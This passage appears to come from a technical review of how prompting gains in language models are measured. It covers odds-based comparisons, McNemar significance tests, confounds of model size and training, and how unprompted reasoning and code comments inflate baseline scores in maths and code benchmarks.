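When p is very small, the gain is about (k − 1) × p, or 6.4p here, which is also small. When p is close to one, the technique removes about 86% of the failures, but there are so few failures that the gain is again small. Comparing odds instead of points is therefore a simple way to check whether a difference between models reflects the technique or just the models' positions on the curve.

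Zheng and colleagues' experiments with 63 prompt combinations on contest problems show how much this can matter. With 100 attempts per problem, Llama 3.0 70B gained almost twice as many points from its best combination as the 8B version did, but the odds rose by a factor of about 1.6 for the larger model and 1.5 for the smaller. For Llama 3.1 the factor was about 1.2 at both sizes. Most of the advantage that large models seemed to have in this experiment could come from their higher starting scores. (A benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, so odds calculated from an average score are only approximate.)

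The same check can also support a threshold. In the maths results from January 2022, chain-of-thought examples multiplied PaLM 62B's odds of a correct answer on MultiArith by about 36. The same factor would predict 96% for PaLM 540B, which reached 94.7%, and 61% for PaLM 8B, which reached only 15.8%. On that benchmark, written reasoning really did help the 8B model less.

Two curves of this form cannot produce a negative gain, because the curve with the technique is higher everywhere. A measured loss must come from chance or from harm done by the technique, such as a faulty plan or an answer in the wrong format. Suppose reasoning first makes 10% of the replies in the example unusable, whatever the model's strength. Models with a direct score above about 88% would then score lower with the technique, while weaker ones would still gain. A fault that is equally common in all models therefore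 causes a net loss in the strongest models first. If only small models lose, either the fault must be much more common in them or they must get little of the benefit.

### How many tasks it takes to see a small gain

With a step-by-step comment, the tuned 14B Qwen model solved 142 of 164 tasks, up from 138, a gain of 2.4 percentage points. Whether this is more than chance depends on how many tasks switched between solved and unsolved. The totals would be the same if the model had gained four tasks and lost none, or gained 24 and lost 20.

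The McNemar test uses only the tasks on which the two prompts gave different results. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which compares 27 combinations of prompt instructions on 164 Python tasks, gives the formula as

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

where b and c are the numbers of tasks that only one of the two prompts solved. Suppose the model gained nine tasks and lost five. The result is 16/14, or 1.14, far below the 3.84 that researchers usually require for statistical significance. If the comment made no difference, each of the 14 changed tasks would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Fourteen coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as nine to five about 42% of the time.

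If gains and losses continued at the same rates, the statistic would grow in proportion to the number of tasks and reach 3.84 at about 550. A common correction, which subtracts one from the difference before squaring it, raises this to about 630 tasks. A study of that size would still have only about a 50% chance of a significant result, because its counts would vary around those rates. An 80% chance would require about 1,120 tasks, nearly seven times the number in HumanEval.

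With 164 tasks and 14 changed results, the split would have to be at least 12 to two, a gain of 6.1 points, to be significant under an exact version of the test. Many of the gains and losses reported for code models are smaller. Some newer benchmarks are large enough to detect smaller differences, such as *VeriContest* (2026), which has 1,006 contest problems and uses exact McNemar tests to compare models.

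Comparing results task by task is better than comparing two totals. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a single score at about four points when a model solves half of 164 tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired differences because much of the variation comes from tasks that are easy or hard under either prompt.

Researchers can also generate many answers per task and average their scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that randomness in the models' answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging can reveal differences several times smaller than a single answer per task can. However, attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent can make a difference look more certain than it is. For example, *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* ran each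 model ten times on 154 Gleam programming tasks and applied the McNemar test, which assumes independent pairs, to all 1,540 pairs of results.

A claim about a threshold needs still more data, because it concerns the difference between two gains. The gain in the example has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If a smaller model's gain were equally uncertain, the two would have to differ by more than six points for the difference to be significant. Finding a significant gain in the large model and no significant gain in the small one is not enough, since the two gains might be nearly the same size and fall on either side of the significance cut-off.

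Studies that compare many models and prompts also produce some striking results by chance. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### What two or three sizes cannot show

Suppose a technique has no effect and a researcher tests it on three sizes of model. Each measured gain is then equally likely to be positive or negative. Two of the eight possible patterns have a loss at the smallest size and a gain at the largest, so a quarter of such studies would appear to show a threshold.

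Even when the effects are real, testing only a few sizes narrows the threshold to a range. In Jiang and colleagues' test, self-planning hurt the 13B model's performance, and the next size up was 175B. If size was the cause, the change could lie anywhere in that 13-fold range, and the researchers could not tell a sudden change from a gradual rise past zero. Testing sizes within the range would help more than testing an even larger model.

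Developers also usually train only one model of each size. Suppose, in line with the findings of Zhao and colleagues, that a model acquires some skill in 20% of training runs at the smallest size, 50% at the next and 80% at the largest. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing a single switch from failure to success, and the switch is equally likely to fall between the first two sizes or the last two. Two developers could therefore publish different thresholds without either having made a mistake. Nobody has tested whether prompting gains in code vary between training runs in this way, and training hundreds of copies of a large model would be prohibitively expensive.

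The effect of size is also hard to separate from the effect of training. Du and colleagues found that models with the same training loss got about the same scores whatever their size, when they shared the same data, tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) and basic design. A threshold in loss therefore corresponds to a threshold in size only if every model trains on the same number of tokens, because a smaller model can reach the same loss by training for longer. The loss threshold of 2.2 is also specific to their setup, since loss values from different training texts or tokenizers are not comparable.

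The chart for the Korean test combines models from different developers, which differ in more than size. The sharp rise began between EXAONE 3.5 32B, which averaged 1%, and Qwen2.5 14B, which is less than half as large. Son and colleagues attribute the smaller model's lead to its having trained on three times as many tokens. But training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, and by that measure the Qwen model used only about 1.3 times as much. Differences in the data or later tuning probably contributed too.

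Differences in release date can also look like effects of size. In Wang and colleagues' study of planning, Qwen3.5 27B was far stronger than the older, slightly larger Qwen3 32B. Newer models usually have better data and more training in reasoning, and their training data may include the benchmark problems or similar ones. If a study's large models are also its newest, researchers can't attribute a difference in prompting gains to size.

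Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences, but it does not separate size from training computation, because a larger model uses more computation even on identical data. A better design would compare models of different sizes at the same loss, using copies saved at intermediate points in training, and measure each one's gain from a prompt. If the gains still differed, size would be a more credible cause. None of the code studies described so far made this comparison.

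### A direct test for emergence in software tasks

*Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) looked for sudden jumps in performance within one model family, CodeGen1-Multi, at 350M, 2.7B, 6.1B and 16.1B parameters. The models had to fix bugs in Java methods, translate Java into C#, and write a short description of a change to a program, with 100 cases for each task. Because prompts can affect whether an ability appears, the researchers tried three prompts for bug fixing and five for translation, but only one for describing changes.

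They scored answers by exact match and by measures of similarity to a reference answer. BLEU counts shared runs of words, and CodeBLEU also compares the structure of the code. For each combination of task, prompt and measure, they fitted a straight line to the four scores, which run from zero to one, and calculated their average distance from the line. They counted an average distance above 0.10 as a sign of emergence, a cut-off they had chosen in advance using invented examples of smooth and sudden curves.

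No distance exceeded 0.06 on the original tasks, and almost all exact-match scores were zero. In the researchers' worked example, the three smaller models fixed no bugs and the largest fixed one in 100. O'Brien and colleagues reported no evidence of emergence in these tasks and concluded that prompt wording affected scores more than model size did.

However, their test could have missed a very large jump. The 16.1B model is much larger than the other three, so its score strongly affects the slope of the fitted line. If the three smaller models had scored zero and the largest 0.65, the average distance from the line would have been about 0.08, or just under 0.10 by the researchers' other formula, which gives more weight to large deviations. The test would therefore have counted a rise from no correct answers to 65% as ordinary growth.

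The choice of measures also limits the result. The researchers treated BLEU as a continuous measure that should reveal gradual progress, but Schaeffer and colleagues had classed it as a sharp measure, which can itself create jumps. Neither BLEU nor CodeBLEU shows whether a program works. The researchers also point out that their largest model was smaller than most of those in which Wei and colleagues had reported emergence. They compared scores across sizes for each prompt separately and did not calculate how much a technique improved scores over a direct prompt, so the study does not test whether prompting gains have a size threshold.

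Only a fall in performance crossed the cut-off. The researchers made small changes to the bug-fixing cases, such as replacing placeholder names with realistic ones, and with one prompt the largest model (16.1B) then did much worse than the smaller models. The cases put each Java method on a single line, and the evaluation scored only the first line of the answer. The largest model had started with a comment and written its code below in the usual multi-line layout, so the code was not scored.

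## How the comparison answer changes which models seem to gain

A prompting gain is the score with the technique minus the comparison score, so it depends equally on both. This is a particular problem for chain-of-thought prompts, because many recent models write out their reasoning whether or not the user asks for it, and some do so even when the user forbids it. These models' comparison scores already include part of the benefit of reasoning, so the prompt seems to add little.

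Suppose, with invented numbers, that models A and B would each solve 30% of problems without written reasoning and 80% with it. Model A writes out its reasoning only when asked, so it scores 30% on a plain request and gains 50 points from a reasoning prompt. Model B reasons unasked on four problems out of five, so it already scores 70% and gains only 10 points. Reasoning prompts will seem to help large models more than small ones if A is the larger model, and less if B is.

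### One question, two comparison answers

To measure this error, Ariel and colleagues tested each of 29 openly available models in three ways. For the chain-of-thought score, they added "Let's think step by step" to the question. For the requested baseline, they asked the model for the final answer without any working but did not restrict its reply. For the forced baseline, they started the model's reply with the opening of the answer and allowed at most 16 more tokens.

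One of their questions is what number to multiply 10 by to get the same result as dividing it by 2/3. The correct answer is 3/2. The table describes the replies of a 30B Qwen3 model.

| Condition | Reply | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested baseline | Explains that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, then answers 3/2 | 84 tokens | Correct |
| Forced baseline | 10 × 3/2 | 12 tokens | Wrong |
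| Chain-of-thought | Restates the problem, reasons through it and answers 3/2 | 218 tokens | Correct |

On this question, the chain-of-thought prompt does no better than asking the model for only the answer, because the model ignored that instruction and wrote out its working anyway. The prompt does help compared with forcing the model to answer without working, since the model then got the question wrong.

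The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks) and HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The researchers held HotpotQA back until the end as a check on their findings. They ran each condition with 24 prompt templates that differed in wording and layout, so that the result would not depend on any single wording. They then repeated the experiment on six more models, four of them between 70B and 675B, and on Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode switched off.

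In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that the researchers reviewed, nothing had prevented the models from reasoning in their comparison answers.

### How often models reasoned anyway

The researchers counted a requested answer as long if it exceeded 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers, and used w for the share of a model's requested answers that were long. On average, w was 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Even when told not to show their working "under any circumstances", models gave long answers to a third of the GSM8K questions.

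A long answer does not always contain reasoning. A language model judge checked 2,525 requested answers for any step towards the answer that was not already in the question. It found one in at most 1% of short answers, and in 44% of long answers on BIG-Bench Hard, 63% on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question, so w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons. Models also gave long answers more often to harder questions, where written reasoning is likely to matter most.

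Switching off a model's built-in reasoning mode does not always stop it from reasoning in its answer. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with this mode off or at its lowest setting. The models wrote out a reasoning step in 5% of answers to yes-or-no questions, 46% of multiple-choice answers and nearly all answers to open-ended maths problems. The answer format mattered even when the underlying question stayed the same. When the researchers rewrote a set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 32B reasoned in 37% of its answers to the yes-or-no versions and 90% of its answers to the open-ended ones.

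Some models also reason in tokens the user never sees. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) found from token logs that GPT-5 had reasoned on 18.2% of multiple-choice questions when they had requested no reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no setting that turned reasoning off. According to Ariel and colleagues, the same is now true of the flagship models of three leading developers.

### The same model gaining 2.7 points or 16.0

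On 398 MATH-500 questions, Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought over its requested answers (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) and 16.0 points over its forced answers (12.5 to 19.5). Its requested answers were long on 79% of the questions. The judge found reasoning in all 80 of the long answers sampled from the model's responses to maths questions in both benchmarks.

On the MATH-500 questions where the 29 smaller models gave long requested answers, those answers were correct 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, their forced answers were correct 17.7% of the time and their chain-of-thought answers 46.9%. This unprompted reasoning therefore gave the models about 70% of the accuracy gain of chain-of-thought answers over forced answers.

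Models that reason unprompted might also differ from the rest in other ways that affect their scores. To rule this out, the researchers changed only the sentence that asked for the final answer and ran the same models again. In every model whose share of long answers changed by at least 20 percentage points, the requested score rose with that share, while forced scores stayed nearly flat. This is good evidence that the reasoning itself raises the comparison score.

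### Models that change places

Some models reason unprompted much more than others, so the choice of baseline changes which models seem to benefit most. The researchers compared the gains of every pair of models under each of the two baselines. Switching baselines reversed which model gained more in about a fifth of the pairs on each benchmark (21% on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard).

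On MATH-500, 314 pairs of models had gains that differed by more than five points under both baselines, and the order still reversed in 50 of them, so the reversals were not all near-ties. When the baseline stayed the same, switching between two randomly chosen prompt templates preserved the order in 92% to 96% of pairs. Reversals also occurred among the four models with 70B parameters or more, in seven of 18 comparisons, although that is a very small sample.

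The baseline can even change whether a technique seems to help. The researchers showed models five example questions with bare answers before each GSM8K question. This lowered the average requested score by 5.7 points but raised the forced score by 2.9. The examples taught the models to answer briefly, cutting the share of long answers from 44% to 4%, so the requested score no longer benefited from unprompted reasoning.

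In 2022, Wei and colleagues compared their chain-of-thought prompts with prompts whose examples gave only answers, so their baseline probably contained little unprompted reasoning. If chain-of-thought prompts show a smaller gain over a plain request to a recent model, the different baseline could be part of the reason.

### Whether larger models gain more

Ariel and colleagues tested the claim that gains grow with model size by counting how many of their eight model series showed this pattern under each baseline. They also fitted a straight line across all the models to see how the gain changed with the comparison score. A slope of 1 means a model with a comparison score ten points higher gained ten points more from the prompt.

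| Benchmark | Series with rising gain, requested | Series with rising gain, forced | Slope, requested | Slope, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | −0.32 | 0.34 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.03 | 1.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

The forced baseline weakens the claim about size on MATH-500 and strengthens it on BIG-Bench Hard, so neither baseline consistently favours the claim. These counts are also fragile, because a series needed only two sizes and a small change in one model's gain could reverse the trend.

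Unprompted reasoning also did not increase steadily with model size, so it can distort a measured threshold in either direction. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 gave long answers 27% of the time at 8B and 41% at 70B. This shrinks the 70B model's measured gain more and could hide growth in the gain with size. On BIG-Bench Hard, Qwen3.5 gave long answers 34% of the time at 9B but only about 2% at 35B and 122B. This shrinks the 9B model's measured gain and could create the appearance of a threshold.

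The slopes differ more clearly. On MATH-500, stronger models seem to gain much more than weaker ones when measured against the forced baseline, but about the same when measured against the requested baseline. Part of this difference comes from the method. When a model reasons unprompted, its requested score rises and its gain over that score shrinks, which lowers the slope.

The researchers' other test avoids this problem by ranking the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale built from many benchmarks. Gains rose with the index under both baselines on all three benchmarks. They rose less steeply under the requested baseline, but the difference was statistically clear only on BIG-Bench Hard. The requested baseline probably understates the advantage of stronger models, though by less than the slopes in the table suggest.

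### Estimating one gain from the other

Let C be a model's score with chain-of-thought, F its forced score and R its requested score. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and that short ones are as accurate as forced answers. The requested score is then a mixture of the two,

R = w × C + (1 − w) × F,

and subtracting it from C gives

C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F).

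The gain over the requested baseline should therefore equal the gain over the forced baseline multiplied by the share of short answers. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, this gives 16.0 × 0.21 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

The next table shows how many pairs of models change order when ranked by forced-baseline gain instead of requested-baseline gain, before and after this correction. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while content scoring also accepts a correct answer in another format.

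| Benchmark and scoring | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, strict | 83 of 406 | 48 |
| MATH-500, strict | 84 of 406 | 24 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, strict | 68 of 378 | 70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, content | 85 of 378 | 47 |
| HotpotQA, content | 84 of 406 | 88 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction works only with content scoring because short requested answers often lacked the required answer box, and strict scoring marked them wrong for this formatting error. On HotpotQA, the correction fails even with content scoring. Many answers are long names, and only 20% of the long answers contained a reasoning step. Chain-of-thought also added little, with a median gain of 0.7 points, so small differences were enough to reorder the models.

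Even on mathematics, the assumption behind the formula is only roughly true. In the median model, long requested answers on MATH-500 closed just under half of the gap between forced and chain-of-thought scores, so the correction will often reduce the gain too much. But the correction takes little work, because an evaluator can estimate w for mathematics from about 50 answers without knowing which are correct.

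### Why forced answers are not a clean control

Starting a model's reply can change its score in ways unrelated to the loss of reasoning. Qwen3.6 35B gave long answers to only 4% of MATH-500 questions, yet it scored 36.2% when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the researchers began its reply. The model rarely reasoned in either condition, so reasoning cannot explain the difference.

Qwen3.5 122B behaved similarly, and the scoring method mattered even more. With content scoring, its gain on MATH-500 was 37 points over forced answers and 47 over requested ones. With strict scoring, its gain over requested answers rose to 82 points, because it usually wrote the requested answer without the required box.

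When Lei and colleagues forced the start of the reply in four other models, average accuracy on open-ended maths problems fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. They did not limit replies to a few words, and some models reasoned inside the answer box or corrected themselves afterwards, but only the first answer counted. A forced start therefore needs a length limit to prevent reasoning. The unusual start may itself have caused some of the fall in accuracy.

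Ariel and colleagues accept that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning. They recommend measuring the gain in the way the model will be used, so a developer who will simply ask for answers should use the requested baseline. They also list narrower limits, which are that all four benchmarks are in English, the required answer format was always the same, and only one model was tested at each of the larger sizes.

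### Where reasoning can appear in a program

None of these studies includes code generation, but the same problem is likely to arise there. A program is an open-ended answer, the kind in which Lei and colleagues found unprompted reasoning almost everywhere. It also has more places for reasoning. A model asked only for a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions of a list might write this:

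```python
def add_odd_numbers(lst):
    # Positions start at 0, so take every second element
    # and keep only the odd numbers.
    return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

An evaluator would normally count this as a direct answer, although the comment contains the reasoning that a chain-of-thought prompt is meant to produce. The model could use the comment when writing the line of code because it wrote the comment first. Prose before the function or a description at the top of it can help in the same way.

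The forced baseline from the maths study would not work for code, because a limit of 16 tokens would cut off almost any function. An evaluator could instead begin the reply with the first line of the function, which would rule out prose before the code but not comments inside it. *Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026) describes training a model to insert blocks of reasoning between pieces of code, wherever they are needed. Even if the evaluator also banned comments, the model could still divide the task into steps with helper functions and descriptive variable names.

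*The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) reports that extracting a program from a model partway through its reasoning is harder than extracting a maths answer. It also estimates that 85% to 88% of reasoning tokens on HumanEval come after the model has settled on an answer, compared with 52% to 75% on MATH-500. A program forced out early may therefore fail even when the model has already found the right method, which would make the gain from reasoning look too large.

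### Code studies with a partial control

BigCodeBench normally begins the model's reply for it. Its public ranking marks the models that started their own replies, because they may have reasoned first, and its results table also records which method was used for each model. Readers can at least see the difference, but the ranking compares models and does not measure prompting gains.

Other studies control what the prompt asks for but not whether the model reasons before writing code. Jin and colleagues define their baseline as code generated without intermediate reasoning steps, but they obtained it by asking for the code directly. The direct prompt in the planning study by Wang and colleagues also left models free to reason first, which may be why some scored lower with their own plans than with the direct prompt.

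*Talking to Itself While Coding* reports the closest test of unprompted reasoning in code. It tested 14 models on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, first with an ordinary request and then with an added instruction to write no comments or explanatory text. The table shows nine of them. The second column is the share of output tokens inside comments under the ordinary request, and the scores are pass@1, in percent.

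| Model | Share in comments | Ordinary request | No comments | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 58.6 | 53.7 | 39.2 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.5 | 72.5 | 65.6 | −6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 39.4 | 59.6 | 46.1 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 37.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 | −1.5 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 36.3 | 55.9 | 56.3 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.6 | 64.3 | 58.2 | −6.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 15.7 | 69.1 | 72.5 | +3.4 |
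| Qwen3 8B | 12.5 | 37.0 | 35.4 | −1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.4 | 85.1 | 84.8 | −0.3 |

The three largest losses all occurred in models that normally comment heavily. Qwen3 235B and MiMo-V2-Flash also comment heavily and had smaller losses, but they largely did not follow the instruction to leave out comments, which still made up about a quarter of their output. Models that normally comment heavily therefore seem to write many fewer correct programs without comments, though part of the loss may come from the instruction forcing an unfamiliar style.

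Another experiment in the same study is further evidence that the content of comments matters. The researchers placed comments by a stronger model at the start of Qwen3 8B's answers, using only problems that the stronger model had solved. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 53.6% to 70.8%. When the researchers made one central point in each set of comments wrong, the score fell to 48.2%.

The choice of baseline could also make two models that respond almost identically to planning seem to respond in opposite ways. The researchers tried a one-call and a two-call planning prompt on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS 120B. Compared with the ordinary request, the four results ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.9, and none was statistically significant. Compared with the no-comment scores, the same prompts would have seemed to raise Gemini's score by 6.3 to 8.8 points and lower GPT-OSS's by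 1.5 to 4.0.

A model can reason at length and still write few comments. Among 16 models that scored at least 80% on LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it writes any code, had the lowest share of comments, at 0.1%. The highest share was 71.4%. Preet and colleagues class GPT-OSS 120B as a model that reasons by default too, so a ban on comments may have left most of its reasoning intact. To measure how much a model reasoned, an evaluator would need to count hidden reasoning, prose and comments together.

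No code study appears to have done this for several sizes of model from one family while also measuring the gain from a planning or step-by-step prompt. Without such a test, a difference in gain between a small and a large code model could come from how much each reasons when asked only for the program.

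## When newer and stronger models gain less

Newer models usually start from higher scores on an old benchmark, so their gains from a prompting technique tend to shrink even if the technique works as well as before. A model that already solves 90% of the tasks can gain at most 10 percentage points.

A gain can also shrink because the technique has stopped working. If developers have trained a model to reason before it answers, a prompt that asks for reasoning may add nothing. A detailed prompt may even make a strong model use a worse method than it would have used without the prompt.

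The results should differ in each case. If a model gains less only because its score is already near the maximum, the prompt should still improve its odds of success by a similar factor, as in the earlier example with two S-shaped curves, and the model should gain more again on harder tasks. A model that already reasons should gain nothing from a request to reason, even on tasks it often fails. If the prompt interferes, the model should score lower with it than without it.

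### Five prompts on older and newer models

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of three developers. It used five prompts and repeated part of an experiment from *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2024), in which models write functions taken from real Python projects.

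| Prompt | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Direct | The task and a request for a Python function in one code block |
| Examples | The same, plus two inputs to the function with their correct outputs |
| Step-by-step | The direct prompt plus an instruction to think carefully and explain each step |
| Contrastive | The step-by-step prompt plus two correct examples and two wrong explanations |
| Reasoning in code | The step-by-step prompt plus an instruction to express all reasoning as code |

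The researchers call the second prompt few-shot, but its examples describe the function the model has to write, not other solved tasks. They made the wrong explanations for the contrastive prompt by shuffling names and numbers in correct ones.

Each model answered every prompt three times, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The researchers removed 23 tasks for which at least one reply had no usable code, leaving 195. Removing these tasks may hide some harm, because a prompt that often led to unusable replies would not lose points for them.

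The paper reports the effects as relative changes, but it also gives the number of tasks solved in each run. The next table averages those numbers over the three runs. The last four columns show how many more tasks each model solved than it did with the direct prompt. A difference of two tasks is about one percentage point.

| Model | Direct | Examples | Step-by-step | Contrastive | Reasoning in code |
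|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

The gain from examples fell from 4.3 percentage points in GPT-3.5 to 1.2 in GPT-4o. In the Qwen pair it rose from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 0.9. These changes are −3.1 and +2.9 percentage points. The paper reports them as −7.4 and +7.9, which are differences between relative changes.

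Rudyk and colleagues conclude that newer GPT models get smaller or even negative gains from structured prompts, while Qwen models continue to benefit substantially, but the task counts support a weaker conclusion. GPT-4o gained slightly more than GPT-3.5 from the contrastive prompt and lost less from reasoning in code, so only the gain from examples shrank noticeably. Qwen2 solved fewer tasks with three of the four techniques than without them, so it did not show a substantial benefit that its successor could continue.

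In the replication, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both solved about 42% of the tasks with the direct prompt, so GPT-4o's smaller gain from examples was not due to having less room to improve. The difference in gains may not be real. In the original experiment, on the same 195 tasks, examples raised GPT-4o's score from 47.7% to 51.6%, a gain of 3.9 points, which is close to the 4.3 points GPT-3.5 gained in the replication. GPT-4o's gains in the two experiments differ by nearly as much as the two models' gains in the replication, and the researchers did no significance tests.

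Ariel and colleagues classify the direct prompt in this study as asking only for the answer, but a model could still reason in comments inside the code block. A newer model that did this more often would appear to gain less from the other prompts.

The step-by-step prompt helped the 7B Mistral model and slightly hurt the 123B one, the opposite of what the size threshold reported in 2022 would predict. The 123B model is newer, but it is also about 17 times larger and received its prompts in a different format, so any of these differences could be responsible.

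All six models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. The results therefore cover the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o but provide little evidence about models from late 2026.

### GPT-4o and o1-mini on software tasks

An older study, *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), did include a reasoning model. It tested methods designed mostly for GPT-3.5 on GPT-4o and o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval, in percent, averaged over three runs.

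| Method | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 90.4 | 93.9 |
| Chain-of-thought | 91.5 | 94.1 |
| Self-collaboration | 90.9 | 95.7 |
| LDB | 94.5 | 96.3 |
| AgentCoder | 96.3 | 95.1 |
| AgentCoder without test feedback | 87.8 | 89.6 |

Self-collaboration has the model play an analyst, a programmer and a tester in turn. LDB runs the program in small blocks and shows the model the values of the program's variables after each one. In AgentCoder, one copy of the model writes tests, and another revises the program when a test fails.

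Wang and colleagues found that these gains were much smaller than those reported for earlier models, partly because GPT-4o had only 9.6 points left to gain. AgentCoder's 5.9-point gain still eliminated about three-fifths of the remaining failures. The chain-of-thought prompt added about two solved tasks for GPT-4o and less than one for o1-mini.

In the chain-of-thought test of o1-mini, the researchers gave the model reasoning written by GPT-4o because OpenAI did not let users make o1-mini write out its own. This reasoning from a weaker model neither helped nor harmed o1-mini, but supplying it is not quite the same as asking o1-mini to reason step by step.

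When the researchers removed the test feedback and the repeated revisions, AgentCoder scored below the direct prompt on both models. The other two methods fell to 90.2% and 91.5% on GPT-4o, close to the model's score with the direct prompt. The researchers conclude that the wording of these prompts mattered little and that the gains came from the results of running the code. But they removed the feedback and the revisions together, so some of the gain may have come from trying again rather than from the feedback.

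Prompting may have interfered with o1-mini's performance on a different task, in which models wrote short summaries of Java functions and a language model rated them from 1 to 5. Telling GPT-4o to find and correct errors in its first summary raised its average rating from 4.14 to 4.42, but the same instruction lowered o1-mini's from 4.23 to 3.76. Both models started with similar ratings and had room to improve, so o1-mini's loss was not a ceiling effect.

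### Step-by-step prompts and strict rules in school maths

In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025), the otherwise constant benefit of one prompting technique shrinks as scores approach the maximum, and a second technique stops working. The study used GSM8K maths problems, not code. Khan compared a direct prompt, a step-by-step prompt and a stricter version of the step-by-step prompt. The stricter version told the model that it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", that it must use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and that it must not use common sense. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

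| Model | Problems tested | Direct | Step-by-step | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

Step-by-step prompting raised scores by 5 points in the two older models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, but by only 2.4 points in GPT-5. However, it multiplied the odds of success by 1.6 for GPT-4o mini, 1.8 for GPT-4o and 1.7 for GPT-5. By that measure, it helped all three models about equally, and GPT-5 gained fewer points because it started with a higher score.

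The prompt with rules multiplied the odds of a correct answer by more than four for GPT-4o but had no effect for GPT-5. In Khan's view, the rules prevent mistakes by the weaker model but constrain the stronger one. In one problem, a party host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests will not come. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and got the cost wrong, whereas with the rules it used only the stated numbers.

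GPT-5 applied the same rules too literally. In another problem, a girl sells 15 cups of lemonade at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. When given the rules, GPT-5 replied that the phrase might mean the same total price and that it could not determine the answer. It gave the correct answer, $70, with the step-by-step prompt.

The evidence is stronger for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. GPT-4o solved only four more problems with the rules than with the step-by-step prompt, and even a split of four to none would happen by chance one time in eight. GPT-5 solved 31 more problems with the step-by-step prompt than with either the rules or the direct prompt, a difference too large to be chance however the errors overlapped. The rules therefore cancelled the benefit of step-by-step reasoning for GPT-5, although it did no worse with them than with a direct prompt.

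The identity of this model is less certain. The paper lists GPT-5 as a preview version dated October 2024, ten months before the date on the released model. In one example, the paper reports a wrong answer of 12, but the working it quotes leads to 15.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests a similar mechanism in models trained specifically for mathematics. These models already write out their solutions in steps, and worked examples in a different style may conflict with how they usually reason.

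### Models that already reason

Results on multiple-choice questions suggest that training in reasoning is why some models gain less from prompting. Preet and colleagues tested eight prompts on ten sets of questions from subjects such as medicine, physics and engineering, none of them about writing code. Eight of the models ran without built-in reasoning, and four were open reasoning models. The direct prompt asked only for the letter of the answer.

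In models without built-in reasoning, a step-by-step prompt raised the average score by 4.4 points, from 48.3% to 52.7%. Four other prompts that asked for reasoning, including one that asked for a plan, raised it by 3.9 to 4.7 points, and the differences among the five were not significant. In the reasoning models, which averaged 70.8% with the direct prompt, none of the five changed the score by more than about half a point.

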